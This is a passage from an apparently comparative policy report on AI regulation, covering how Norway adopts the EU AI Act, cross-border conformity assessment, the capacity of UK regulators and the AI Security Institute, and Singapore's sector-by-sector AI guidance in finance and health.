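National authorities enforce most of the Act. In Norway, several regulators do this, coordinated by the communications authority, Nkom. But only the Commission may supervise the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, appoint outside experts to examine it and fine the developer. In urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market. The ministry's November note describes the detailed procedure, which the Commission adopted in July 2026.

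Norway has no part in choosing the Commission, and the ministry concluded as early as 2024 that these powers would need adaptations. There are three plausible solutions.

- **The Commission acts in Norway directly.** This gives a developer one supervisor for the whole market. Norway would hand public power to an institution in which it has no say, and under its constitution parliament needs a three-quarters majority for that unless the transfer is a minor one.
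- **The EFTA Surveillance Authority takes the formal decision.** This body already checks whether Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow EEA rules. The two sides found a similar solution for financial markets in 2016, when they agreed that EU agencies would draft decisions on firms in the three countries and the authority would adopt them.
- **A Norwegian regulator does the work.** This is the cleanest constitutionally, but Nkom would have to examine some of the world's most complex models, and it might reach a different result from the Commission.

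The 2016 solution looks the most workable for AI too, because it needs only one technical investigation. The amendments have widened the question by giving the Commission more power over general-purpose models and some large online services. In November, the ministry was still assessing which adaptations were needed.

This matters even though the ministry notes that Norway has few or no developers of such models, because Norwegian organisations use them every day. If the Commission ordered a dangerous model off the EU market, the developer could go on selling it in Norway unless the adaptation covered such orders.

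### What applies in the meantime

The GDPR is part of Norwegian law, so a rejected job applicant in Bergen can already challenge a fully automated decision, but she cannot rely on the duties in the AI Act. A Norwegian bank that serves only Norwegian customers does not have to follow the Act's rule on chatbots. The two new EU bans do not apply in Norway either.

The government has acted on some subjects without waiting for the Act. In October 2026 it announced a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places and an expert group to advise on permanent national rules (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). In November it announced a fast-working group on what AI means for the country's basic security interests (*Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). Security policy lies outside the EEA Agreement,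 so Norway can set its own rules there. It has less freedom with the glasses because they are goods in the single market, and any permanent ban would have to be justifiable under the EEA's trade rules.

### When the Act applies to foreign companies

Article 2 of the AI Act determines which companies have to comply, and a company is not exempt just because its head office is outside the EU.

1. A developer sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU. A company in Singapore that licenses its hiring tool to a bank in Frankfurt has to meet the developer's duties.
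2. A developer or deployer is outside the EU, but people use the system's output inside it. A recruitment agency in Tokyo that ranks candidates for an employer in Paris is an example. So is a Norwegian fund manager that uses AI to make investment decisions for a fund in the EU, BAHR explains.
3. A deployer is based in the EU, wherever it bought the system.

The Act does not cover a Toronto hospital that uses AI on its own patients, even if the hospital also has a branch in Lyon, as long as nobody in Lyon uses the results. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the Tokyo agency's report reaches Paris without the agency's knowledge. The agency can argue that it never intended any use there, and the Act's preamble gives that argument some support.

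The Act may be difficult to enforce against a small foreign company with no office or property in the EU. It therefore requires foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who holds the documents and answers to the authorities. Norwegian developers count as foreign for this purpose until the Act is part of the EEA Agreement. If Norway has not adopted it by December 2027, a company in Oslo that sells hiring software in Sweden will need a representative in the EU.

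The other five governments cannot exempt their exporters from these duties and need not copy them to help those exporters, but they can influence how much it costs to comply with two systems. The pressure to align with the EU is strongest in Switzerland and the UK, which send it around half and around two fifths of their exports, while Canada sells most of its goods to the United States. The British government still follows changes to the EU's text. In January 2026 it gave Parliament a memorandum on the proposed amendments, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules (COM(2025)836)* (2026).

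### Who checks the product: the Swiss medical device case

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under the AI Act, some developers, such as those of hiring tools, assess their own systems, write up the evidence and sign a declaration. Makers of products such as medical devices often need an assessment by an independent testing company, which EU law calls a notified body. A product that passes carries the CE mark and can be sold throughout the single market.

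Independent checks take time and money, so exporters want to avoid doing them twice. Under a mutual recognition agreement, two markets accept each other's assessments. Switzerland has had one with the EU since 2002, covering 20 product groups, and the effects when part of it failed show how useful such an agreement is.

The chapter on medical devices worked because Swiss and EU rules were equivalent. On 26 May 2021 a stricter EU regulation on medical devices began to apply. Switzerland had adapted its own law in time, but the EU declined to update the chapter while the two sides had no agreement on the wider institutional questions in their relationship. The Federal Council broke off the negotiations on those questions the same day. Overnight, Swiss manufacturers became ordinary foreign suppliers:

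- each needed an authorised representative in the EU and had to name an importer on its labels;
- certificates from the only Swiss notified body for medical devices lost their value in the EU;
- manufacturers in the EU faced similar duties to appoint a representative in Switzerland.

Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates on its own initiative because its hospitals depended on imported devices. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, put the cost to Swiss exporters at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that. The cost was painful but small relative to the industry's exports, and trade did not collapse. In December 2024 Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a package that would update the agreement, subject to approval in Switzerland.

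The Swiss chapter lapsed even though Switzerland had matched the EU's rules, because the EU could withhold the update for reasons unrelated to medical devices. A government that copies the AI Act in the hope of easier trade may likewise take on its duties without gaining EU recognition.

The EU can sometimes recognise another country's certificates without that country copying EU rules. Some EU agreements, such as the one with Japan, let testing bodies on one side certify products against the other side's rules. Article 39 of the AI Act allows this for AI if the EU has an agreement with the country concerned. A laboratory in Singapore could in principle certify products for the EU without Singapore adopting the EU's rules. None of the six countries has such an agreement for AI so far. An agreement would not help with the hiring tool, because its developer does the assessment itself and there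 is no outside certificate to recognise.

### Shared standards and comparison tables

Governments can reduce duplicate work without a treaty by relying on the same technical standards, which describe in detail how to do something, such as test a system for errors. In the EU, a company that follows a standard the Commission has formally approved for the AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

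Norway, Switzerland and the UK can take part in writing these standards because their national standards bodies belong to the European standards organisations. Norway therefore has more influence over the standards than over the Act itself, though it doesn't necessarily use that influence. *Roper varsko om viktig høring* (Røise, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Standards Norway urged companies to reply to a consultation that would help determine how Europe uses AI, and heard little from the Norwegian technology sector. Singapore, Canada and Japan can contribute mainly through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose work the European bodies sometimes adopt.

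Following an international standard does not automatically satisfy the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies use, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The Act also requires the product itself to be safe and accurate enough, and a developer with a well-run management system could still sell a poor hiring tool.

Official comparison tables, often called crosswalks, go less far. In October 2023, Singapore and the US standards agency, NIST, published one that matches the items in Singapore's AI Verify testing framework with those in NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Japan and NIST have done the same for their guidance. A company that has completed one framework can see which parts of the other it has already covered and reuse its test results and documents.

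These tables carry no legal weight with third parties. A German authority will not accept an AI Verify report in place of the documents the Act requires, however well the two match. The tables are most useful between voluntary frameworks, where nobody needs a certificate. They are a sensible measure for countries that don't want to copy the Act, because they save exporters some paperwork and cost governments little, but they do not replace recognition.

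### One product from Oslo, Zurich and Singapore

Three companies, in Oslo, Zurich and Singapore, make software that examines chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer, and each wants to sell it at home and in the EU. Because doctors use the software for diagnosis, the EU's medical device rules normally require a notified body to assess it. That requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act, whose duties for such software will apply from August 2028.

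| Company | To sell at home | To sell in the EU now | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | A notified body's assessment and the CE mark | Nothing more, as the same certificate is valid | An AI check within the same assessment; a representative in the EU if Norway has not adopted the Act by then |
| Zurich | The same EU assessment, which Switzerland accepts on its own initiative | A representative and an importer in the EU | An AI check within the same assessment; a representative for the AI duties, possibly the same firm |
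| Singapore | Registration with the Health Sciences Authority | A notified body's assessment, a representative and an importer | An AI check within the same assessment; a representative for the AI duties |

The Oslo company has the easiest position, thanks to the EEA. However, if Norway's delay lasts until August 2028, the EU will treat the company as part of the single market under the device rules but as foreign under the AI rules, even though its product and certificate are the same. A Norwegian notified body might also lose business, because the EU could not treat it as competent for the AI part.

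The Zurich company pays for one assessment and some additional administration. A Swiss AI law with its own product checks would add a second assessment. Any Swiss rules on transparency or discrimination would mostly affect the hospital that uses the software.

The order of the two applications matters for the Singapore company. Its home regulator can shorten its review if an EU notified body or another foreign regulator it trusts has already approved the device. EU bodies do not shorten their assessments for devices approved in Singapore. The company can reuse its clinical data and test reports in Europe but has to pay for the full assessment. If it sells only in Singapore, it has no costs from the AI Act.

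In a separate revision of the medical device rules, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk duties and add AI requirements to the device rules later. If the EU adopts this, the last column of the table will change for all three companies, and the EU will regulate medical AI largely by sector.

### A moving target

That proposal and the Digital Omnibus have weakened the case for copying the Act early. A country that had enacted the original dates in 2025 would have started enforcing duties on hiring tools in August 2026, 16 months before the EU. Its companies would have had to comply without the European standards that explain how. Norway's delay now looks less harmful, because the country can adopt the amended text in one step.

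One way to keep up with a changing law is for parliament to put the main duties in a statute and leave dates and technical lists to regulations, which ministers can change faster. Norway's labour and welfare agency, Nav, supported open powers of this kind in its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), so that the government can fill in the detail as it gains experience. This lets ministers decide more and parliament less. Norway's parliament loses little, because it can change so little of the text anyway. The loss would be greater in Canada or Japan, where parliament could write its own rules.

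### Pressure from the United States

Trade with the United States is a reason not to adopt an EU-style AI law. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminate against American technology companies. An EU-style AI law would be an obvious target, since most of the developers it would burden are American.

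The UK and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that is not legally binding, on 18 September 2025. The two governments promised to promote AI policies favourable to innovation, and their AI institutes agreed to work together on testing. The memorandum was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. The United States suspended it that December, and press reports attributed this to frustration over Britain's digital services tax, food standards and online safety rules. Talks continued into 2026. The UK had no general AI law at the time, but its restraint on AI did not protect the deal from disputes over other issues.

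The pressure on Canada has been more direct. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and within days Canada cancelled the tax. No comparable demand has stopped a Canadian AI law, but after giving up a tax already in force, the government will think carefully before putting new costs on the same companies.

Treaties already set some limits. The trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico prohibits governments from demanding a software owner's source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of sale. Japan has a similar agreement with the United States. Both make exceptions for regulators that need the code for a particular investigation or inspection. So Canada and Japan can require risk assessments and documents from every developer, and can ask for code when something has gone wrong, but routinely requiring the code before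 sale could break these agreements. This isn't a serious obstacle for most AI laws.

Norway would have little room to give up the AI Act if the United States objected to it, because doing so would damage Norway's position in the EU market, which matters much more to Norway than the US market.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect", and her 2020 book of that title describes two ways this happens. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and governments may pass similar laws. In a 2022 report, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected the draft AI Act to have some of both effects, particularly for large American companies with high-risk systems.

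Data protection provides the best evidence in favour. Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide in 2018, and Switzerland and Japan both strengthened their privacy protections with the EU in mind. But the EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, so a government that matched the rules gained a valuable benefit for all its companies. The AI Act offers no equivalent benefit.

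The evidence on companies and AI is mixed. Software is easier to vary by region than a car or a chemical. In 2024, Apple held back new AI features from EU users, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta held back a model that handles both images and text, citing regulatory uncertainty. Neither decision concerned the AI Act's high-risk duties, but both companies found it practical to treat the EU differently from other markets. A developer of hiring software could do the same by documenting only the version it sells in Europe. If it found a bias in the shared model, though, it would probably fix it for all countries, since keeping a biased version elsewhere would save nothing and be hard to defend in court.

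Outside Europe, South Korea has come closest to the EU's design. Its general AI law took effect in January 2026 and sets special duties for "high-impact" AI. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), compared with €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches of the EU's law. Of the six countries covered here, only Norway is adopting the EU's Act, and it is doing so because of a treaty.

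This record counts against the stronger versions of Bradford's argument, at least for legislation. It is weaker evidence about companies, because the duties that cost developers most do not yet apply anywhere. The first real test will come after December 2027, when companies outside the EU have to decide whether to build one hiring tool for all markets or a separate one for the EU.

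## Judging whether regulators can do the work

Whatever law a country passes on hiring tools, a regulator has to be able to find out what a particular tool does and make its owner fix it. Regulator capacity is the staff, expertise, money and legal powers a regulator has for overseeing AI. Ministers tend to describe it in general terms, which makes regulatory systems hard to compare. Four questions make capacity easier to check.

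- **Technical staff.** How many employees could test a system themselves? With the hiring tool, they would have to run matched applications from men and women through it and work out why the scores differ.
- **Budget.** How much can the regulator spend on AI each year after inflation, and who decides the amount? The sum has to cover the cost of losing a court case against a large company.
- **Power to demand information.** Can the regulator make the deployer hand over documents, and does its power extend to the developer? A bank may hold little more than a user manual.
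- **Power to order changes.** Can the regulator make a company repair a system or stop using it, and what happens if the company refuses?

The weakest of the four usually limits what a regulator can do. A regulator with skilled testers but no right to information can test only what companies choose to show it, and one with strong powers but no testers collects documents it cannot assess.

Some powers can partly replace staff. British financial regulators can make a firm pay for a review by an outside expert, and the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is getting a similar power. This moves most of the cost to the firm, but the regulator still needs staff who can judge the review's quality.

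### How each approach uses specialists

When a country adapts its sector laws, a hiring tool, a credit score and a program that reads X-rays go to different regulators, and each needs somebody who understands machine learning. A small regulator may see two AI cases a year, too few to keep a specialist busy. Much of the work starts with a complaint, so these regulators also need investigators and money for lawyers.

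Under a general AI law, a new or enlarged authority has to recruit a whole team at once, usually before a date fixed in the statute, and then review developers' documents on subjects from exams to border control. It still depends on sector regulators for specialist decisions, such as the medical judgement of how many tumours a program may miss.

Suppose a hypothetical country has ten regulators. If it adapts its sector laws, each regulator employs four AI specialists. If it passes a general AI law, a central authority employs 25, and each regulator keeps one liaison officer who knows the field and works with the central team.

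| Assumption (all figures invented) | Sectoral adaptation | Central team | Fewer staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 × 4 = 40 | 25 + 10 = 35 | Central team |
| Three specialists per regulator are enough | 10 × 3 = 30 | 25 + 10 = 35 | Sectoral |
| Each regulator needs two liaison officers | 10 × 4 = 40 | 25 + 20 = 45 | Sectoral |
| The country has five regulators | 5 × 4 = 20 | 25 + 5 = 30 | Sectoral |
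| The country has 13 regulators | 13 × 4 = 52 | 25 + 13 = 38 | Central team |

With the starting figures, the two designs need the same number of people when there are a little over eight regulators. The saving from a central team depends on how much work the liaison officers can leave to it. A medicines regulator can hardly delegate its judgement of diagnostic software, so it would probably keep several specialists of its own. If three of the ten regulators kept all four of their specialists, the second design would need 44 people and the saving would disappear.

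The kind of cases regulators face matters as much as the number of specialists. If a routine case takes three specialists, ten sector regulators can each run one at the same time, while a central team of 25 can run only eight, so two sectors have to wait. But if a developer updates a model that banks, insurers and landlords all use, and the investigation needs ten people, no sector regulator has enough staff, while the central team can assign ten and still have 15 for other work. A country that mostly expects separate, ordinary cases therefore has less reason to centralise than one worried about a fault in a widely used model.

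### What UK regulators told Parliament

The UK has kept the sectoral approach, and Computer Weekly counts at least 13 UK regulators whose responsibilities touch AI. Three of them gave evidence on 4 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, which published it in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Their resources differ greatly.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in Great Britain, so it would handle the case of the biased hiring tool. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that its budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. She said the budget had not changed since, though a small rise was expected in the coming financial year. She called this a 35% cut over ten years, during which the commission also took on new work such as gender pay gap reporting.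 In her view, the commission has strong powers to examine the data behind a discriminatory system but lacks the capacity to use them.

The commission has been consistent in asking for more money, though any regulator doing so has an interest in overstating its need. Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* reports that the commission had already asked for more resources in its response to the government's 2023 AI white paper. Its cases are also expensive. It supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because face recognition software did not recognise him. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded to go to court alone.

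Ofcom, the communications regulator, is much better staffed. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, counted around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, though the two groups may overlap. This is partly because Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, whereas the EHRC depends on a government grant. Even so, Ofcom estimates that its online safety duties cover about 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each AI specialist.

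William Malcolm of the ICO said the regulator had the powers it needed over personal data and worked within its budget. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 will let it compel witnesses and require technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. None of the three regulators can veto a new AI product before launch. Organisations must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no general right of approval.

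An order also takes time and money to enforce. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet, about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British people's data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The ICO won its appeal on that point in October 2025, more than three years after its order, but the rest of the company's appeal still had to be heard.

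| UK body | Technical staff | Money | Can it demand information? | Can it order changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Capacity is its main complaint | £17.1 million a year, almost unchanged since 2012 | Yes, in discrimination cases | Yes, by legal notice or through the courts, but it cannot fine |
| ICO | Some, spread across the whole economy | Mainly fees from organisations that use personal data | Yes, with wider powers on the way | Yes, with fines |
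| Ofcom | About 100 technology and 60 AI specialists | Mainly fees from the industries it regulates | Yes, from services in its sectors | Yes, with fines; in February it had not yet tried its power to seek court orders blocking a service |
| AI Security Institute | More than 100 | Government funding | No | No |

The strongest technical teams do not work on the hiring tool, and the EHRC cannot borrow Ofcom's specialists whenever it needs them. Some fields have no strong regulator at all. Stephenson gave the example of social security, where she said the tax authority had used AI to look for child benefit claimants who had moved abroad, and 63% of the people in those cases had not left permanently.

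In February 2024 the previous UK government announced £10 million to build regulators' AI skills, which is less than £800,000 each if 13 regulators share it equally. The current government promised in early 2025 to discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had held no such discussion with the EHRC.

In its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulators, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government's reply was due on 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

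### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute has plenty of expertise but no powers, the opposite of the EHRC's problem. The government set up its predecessor, a taskforce, in 2023 with £100 million, ten times what it later offered the regulators. The institute opened that November as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its specialists test what the strongest models can do, including whether they help users attack computer networks, and how easily users can get round the models' safeguards.

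No law requires a developer to give the institute access to its models, and the institute cannot delay a release or order a fix. It relies on agreements with developers for access. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published results from joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had provided before release.

In his October 2026 statement, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, including at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So voluntary access was still working, and for models from abroad it may have achieved more than a British legal power would have. But the institute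 could lose this access at any time, so it is a weak basis for any law that relies on the institute's tests.

The institute's work also does not replace that of a sector regulator. Its tests might show that a model can write malicious code, but not whether a bank ranks job applicants fairly. Breeze nevertheless called the institute very helpful to Ofcom, which has no powers over the underlying models.

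### Figures from the other five countries

Official figures exist for several of the other countries, but they mostly describe research or the state's own use of AI.

In **Switzerland**, the two million francs is an annual figure. In December 2025 the government took note of a plan for AI in the federal administration and left its funding open until the spring, according to the Federal Council (Bundesrat) in *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). In February 2026 the Federal Chancellery, which runs the plan, learned that the funding had been cut to two million, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesverwaltung kündigt neue Priorisierung ihrer KI-Projekte an* (2026).

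Hediger reports in *Bundesverwaltung priorisiert KI-Strategiemassnahmen* that the money supports offices that use AI themselves, through measures such as an internal text generator for staff and documents on the legal framework. The administration is pursuing some of its measures more slowly and will review them by the end of 2028. It has 116 AI projects under way, so two million francs is about 17,000 per project. By comparison, Swiss IT Magazine reported in March 2026 that the federal government was seeking suppliers of data and AI services worth 57 million francs, so buying AI evidently gets more money than learning to manage it.

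Supervising companies would need separate funding. The draft law due in spring 2027 covers supervision, and a Swiss bill must come with an estimate of its effects on staff and finances. That estimate will be the first real evidence of whether the government expects anyone to enforce its new rules.

In **Norway**, Nkom, the coordinating authority for the AI Act, already supervises telecommunications and post, so it has experience inspecting companies but needs new skills for AI. In June the government launched KI Norge, a national forum for responsible AI, as Digi.no reports, but it advises and does not supervise. Nkom's AI funding depends on the annual state budget, so members of parliament should ask for the number of staff positions before they vote on the bill.

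**Canada**'s 2024 federal budget included 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for an AI safety institute and 5.1 million for 2025–26 to help the office of a proposed AI commissioner start enforcing the AI bill. The institute's funding would have averaged about twice the office's per year. The institute opened in November 2024, but the bill later lapsed and the commissioner's office never opened.

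Singapore put 50 million Singapore dollars into a research centre for trustworthy technology in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, with a few dozen people. In December 2025 the Japanese government said it would double the staff and work towards about 200. The two institutes, like Britain's, cannot give orders to companies. Existing regulators handle enforcement in all three countries, and their AI staff are harder to count because they also do other work.

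### How ready were the EU's authorities?

The EU AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. Member states must report to the Commission on these resources every two years.

EU member states had to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Germany's cabinet did not approve its implementing bill until February 2026. These delays contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules. The EU's experience is a warning for Norway that a legal deadline does not ensure that regulators have the staff they need.

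Among the countries that moved faster, Spain created a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies in September 2025 and planned a central office to coordinate them. Ireland, a small state with a horizontal law, therefore ended up with more regulators than the invented example above, and with the same need for specialists in each.

### Four ways to share capacity

Governments rarely give every regulator its own AI team. They try to make scarce people go further, with mixed results.

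#### Cooperation forums

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in 2020 with three regulators and now has four: Ofcom, the ICO, the competition authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. They pool knowledge and advise companies together, and they have collected evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The EHRC is not a member, although it worked with the forum on a project about fairness in AI. Breeze told the committee that four members was about right for now, partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. That is sensible, but a limit of four leaves at least nine regulators outside. A forum also does not add staff. When Ofcom and the ICO dealt with concerns about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, they worked with each other directly.

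A forum of regulators is failing if its members pass complaints to one another and none takes them up, or if two members give companies conflicting advice. To check how well complaints are handled, a reviewer can follow ten that involve more than one regulator and record how long each took to reach one that acted. Counting the forum's meetings and publications will not reveal either problem.

#### Shared testing institutes

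A testing institute can serve many regulators at once, and a country without one can use another country's published results. Shared testing works best for questions about the model itself, because every regulator needs the same answer. It fails if developers provide models only after release or if regulators never use the results. Governments can easily miss the second problem because the institute may still produce excellent research. They can check by asking each regulator which decisions it changed because of a test.

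#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests a new product with a regulator's advice. The ICO has run one for five years, and Malcolm said it had given companies the feedback they need. He also said companies often complain that a sandbox run by one regulator covers only that regulator's law, when they want answers from every regulator concerned. The ICO is considering trials with several regulators or with groups of companies that share a problem.

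Norway's data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021. One of its first participants was the welfare agency, Nav, which wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need longer support. The authority concluded that Nav could probably use such a prediction to support its decisions, but that its legal basis for training the system on people's records was uncertain. This was useful because it identified a legal problem before Nav used the system on anyone.

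Sandboxes take a lot of staff time for each product and reach only companies that volunteer. Tom Gordon, an MP on the Joint Committee, said it was unclear whether they tested for harm to human rights at all. Malcolm's answer was mostly about making sandboxes faster and broader. If the regulator never publishes the advice it gives participants, or takes people off investigations to run the trial, the sandbox probably uses more capacity than it creates.

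#### Secondments

A testing institute could lend two specialists to Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission for a six-month investigation of hiring software, an arrangement known as a secondment. This would cost far less than a permanent team. The specialists would also learn what evidence a court needs, which few pick up in a laboratory.

Regulators can lend each other specialists only when they have people to spare, and they usually need them at the same time, for example after a widely used model fails. Borrowing specialists from AI companies avoids that problem but creates a conflict of interest, so it suits training better than casework. A six-month secondment builds capacity only if the regulator's own staff can repeat the analysis on the next hiring tool after the specialist leaves.

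## Adapting rules sector by sector: Singapore

Singapore has no general AI law. It adapts the rules of each sector and passes a short statute when a particular harm seems to need one.

Singapore regulates AI in three layers. A central body writes general guidance for anyone who builds or uses AI, sector regulators turn the same ideas into expectations for the companies they supervise, and Parliament passes laws against specific harms. Technology-neutral laws also apply to AI. In an October 2025 reply to Parliament, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act as broad laws that already cover many AI risks.

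Sector guidance has sometimes come before general guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published principles for the fair use of AI in November 2018, two months before the first general framework came out.

### The general guidance

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, writes most of the general guidance. It published the Model AI Governance Framework with the data protection commission in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The framework is a handbook for companies, and its most practical part helps them decide how closely a person should be involved in a decision, based on how likely a harmful mistake is and how severe the harm would be. A program that recommends songs can run alone, but a recruiter should normally make the final decision when a program ranks job applicants,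 because a mistake could deprive someone of a job.

A second version, from May 2024, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Its nine subjects include training data, incident reporting and ways to show where content came from. It also focuses more on developers, because a bank that uses another company's chatbot cannot explain how it was trained. IMDA proposed that developers disclose their data, test results and safety measures in a standard form, much as food companies list ingredients. Conventus Law reports that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, has since announced a study of "nutrition labels" for AI applications.

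The third version, released in January 2026, is for AI agents. MDDI (2026) explained to Parliament in May that organisations should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent and what data it can access. A bank's recruiting agent could therefore sort applications and propose interview times, but a person would approve the rejections.

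All three versions are voluntary.

### AI Verify

AI Verify is a software toolkit that lets a company test its own AI system against 11 principles. IMDA launched it as a pilot in 2022 and made the code public in 2023. The company runs technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability on its own computers. For principles that software can't measure, such as accountability, the company answers questions about its procedures and lists supporting evidence.

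The fairness test for the hiring tool works roughly like this. The bank supplies the model and a set of past applications, each marked as qualified or not. It then picks a definition of fairness, for instance that the tool should wrongly reject the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Suppose the applications include 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and the tool shortlists 80 of the men and 60 of the women. It has wrongly rejected 20% of the men and 40% of the women, and the report shows the difference.

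AI Verify sets no ethical standard, so its report does not pass or fail the tool. The bank decides whether a gap of 20 percentage points is acceptable and whether to share the result with anyone outside. The choice of fairness measure also matters, since a tool can satisfy one and fail another. The toolkit is a good way for an honest company to find problems, but a regulator can't use it to confirm that a company looked for them.

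The original tests suit programs that classify or score. In 2024, IMDA released a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### Finance: from principles to supervision

In the financial sector, Singapore's guidance has become firmer over time. MAS began with the 2018 principles, worked with banks on methods for applying them, and reviewed how selected banks managed AI in 2024. It opened a consultation on formal guidelines on 13 November 2025 and issued the final text on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on staff skills and controls over an AI system's whole life by 7 October 2028.

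The guidelines apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations:

- the institution makes clear who is accountable for AI risks;
- it identifies, assesses and manages those risks from design to retirement;
- it manages the risks of AI that it buys from others;
- it does all this in proportion to the risk.

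In the November 2025 draft, MAS was more specific about how to start. Institutions were to keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The inventory may be the most useful requirement, because a bank can't manage AI systems it has never listed.

MAS's expectation about bought-in AI helps it influence developers it cannot regulate directly, because financial institutions remain accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). A large bank can demand test results before it buys a hiring tool, but a small payments company that rents a model from one of the biggest American developers has much less bargaining power.

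MAS also got the industry to work out the practical details. In March 2026 it published a toolkit that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped write. The toolkit includes case studies of what individual institutions learned and a handbook with the same structure as the draft guidelines, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*. This makes the expectations easier to meet, but it also gives the largest firms a lot of influence over what counts as good practice.

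#### What happens to a bank that ignores the guidelines

MAS guidelines are not legally binding, and breaching one is neither a crime nor a ground for a civil penalty. But MAS may consider a breach when it assesses how risky an institution is, and may require the institution to fix the problem, as Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains for the existing guidelines on outsourcing and technology. MAS notices are binding, and breaching one is an offence.

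Banks are unlikely to treat a MAS guideline as optional, even though it is not legally binding, because they have seen MAS use its general powers against DBS, Singapore's largest bank. After repeated service failures at DBS, MAS raised the additional capital the bank had to hold to about 1.6 billion Singapore dollars in 2023, and then barred it from non-essential technology changes for six months. The failures did not involve AI.

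MAS will consult the financial sector again in 2027 about additional guidance for AI agents, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

### Health: binding rules for the product, advice for its use

Software that examines X-rays for signs of cancer is a medical device in Singapore, whether or not it uses AI. Under the Health Products Act, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA) sorts devices into four risk classes and must register all but the lowest class before anyone sells them. Supplying an unregistered device can bring a fine of up to 50,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both.

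The HSA did not need a new statute for AI and instead added a chapter to its guidance on medical software. A developer's application to register an AI device should describe the training and test data, the model's accuracy, and the points at which a doctor can intervene. If the device keeps learning after sale, the developer also has to explain how it will control the changes. The chapter is guidance, but it is in effect binding because the HSA can refuse registration to a company that does not supply convincing evidence.

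The hospital that uses the device has more freedom. The health ministry's AI in Healthcare Guidelines, updated in 2026, recommend good practice to developers and hospitals but carry no penalties. If doctors stop checking the program's results, that breaks no AI rule, though a patient could sue for negligence and the ministry licenses the hospital.

Other fields have only advice so far. The courts issued a guide to generative AI for people filing court documents, and the Ministry of Law proposed one for lawyers in September 2025, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*.

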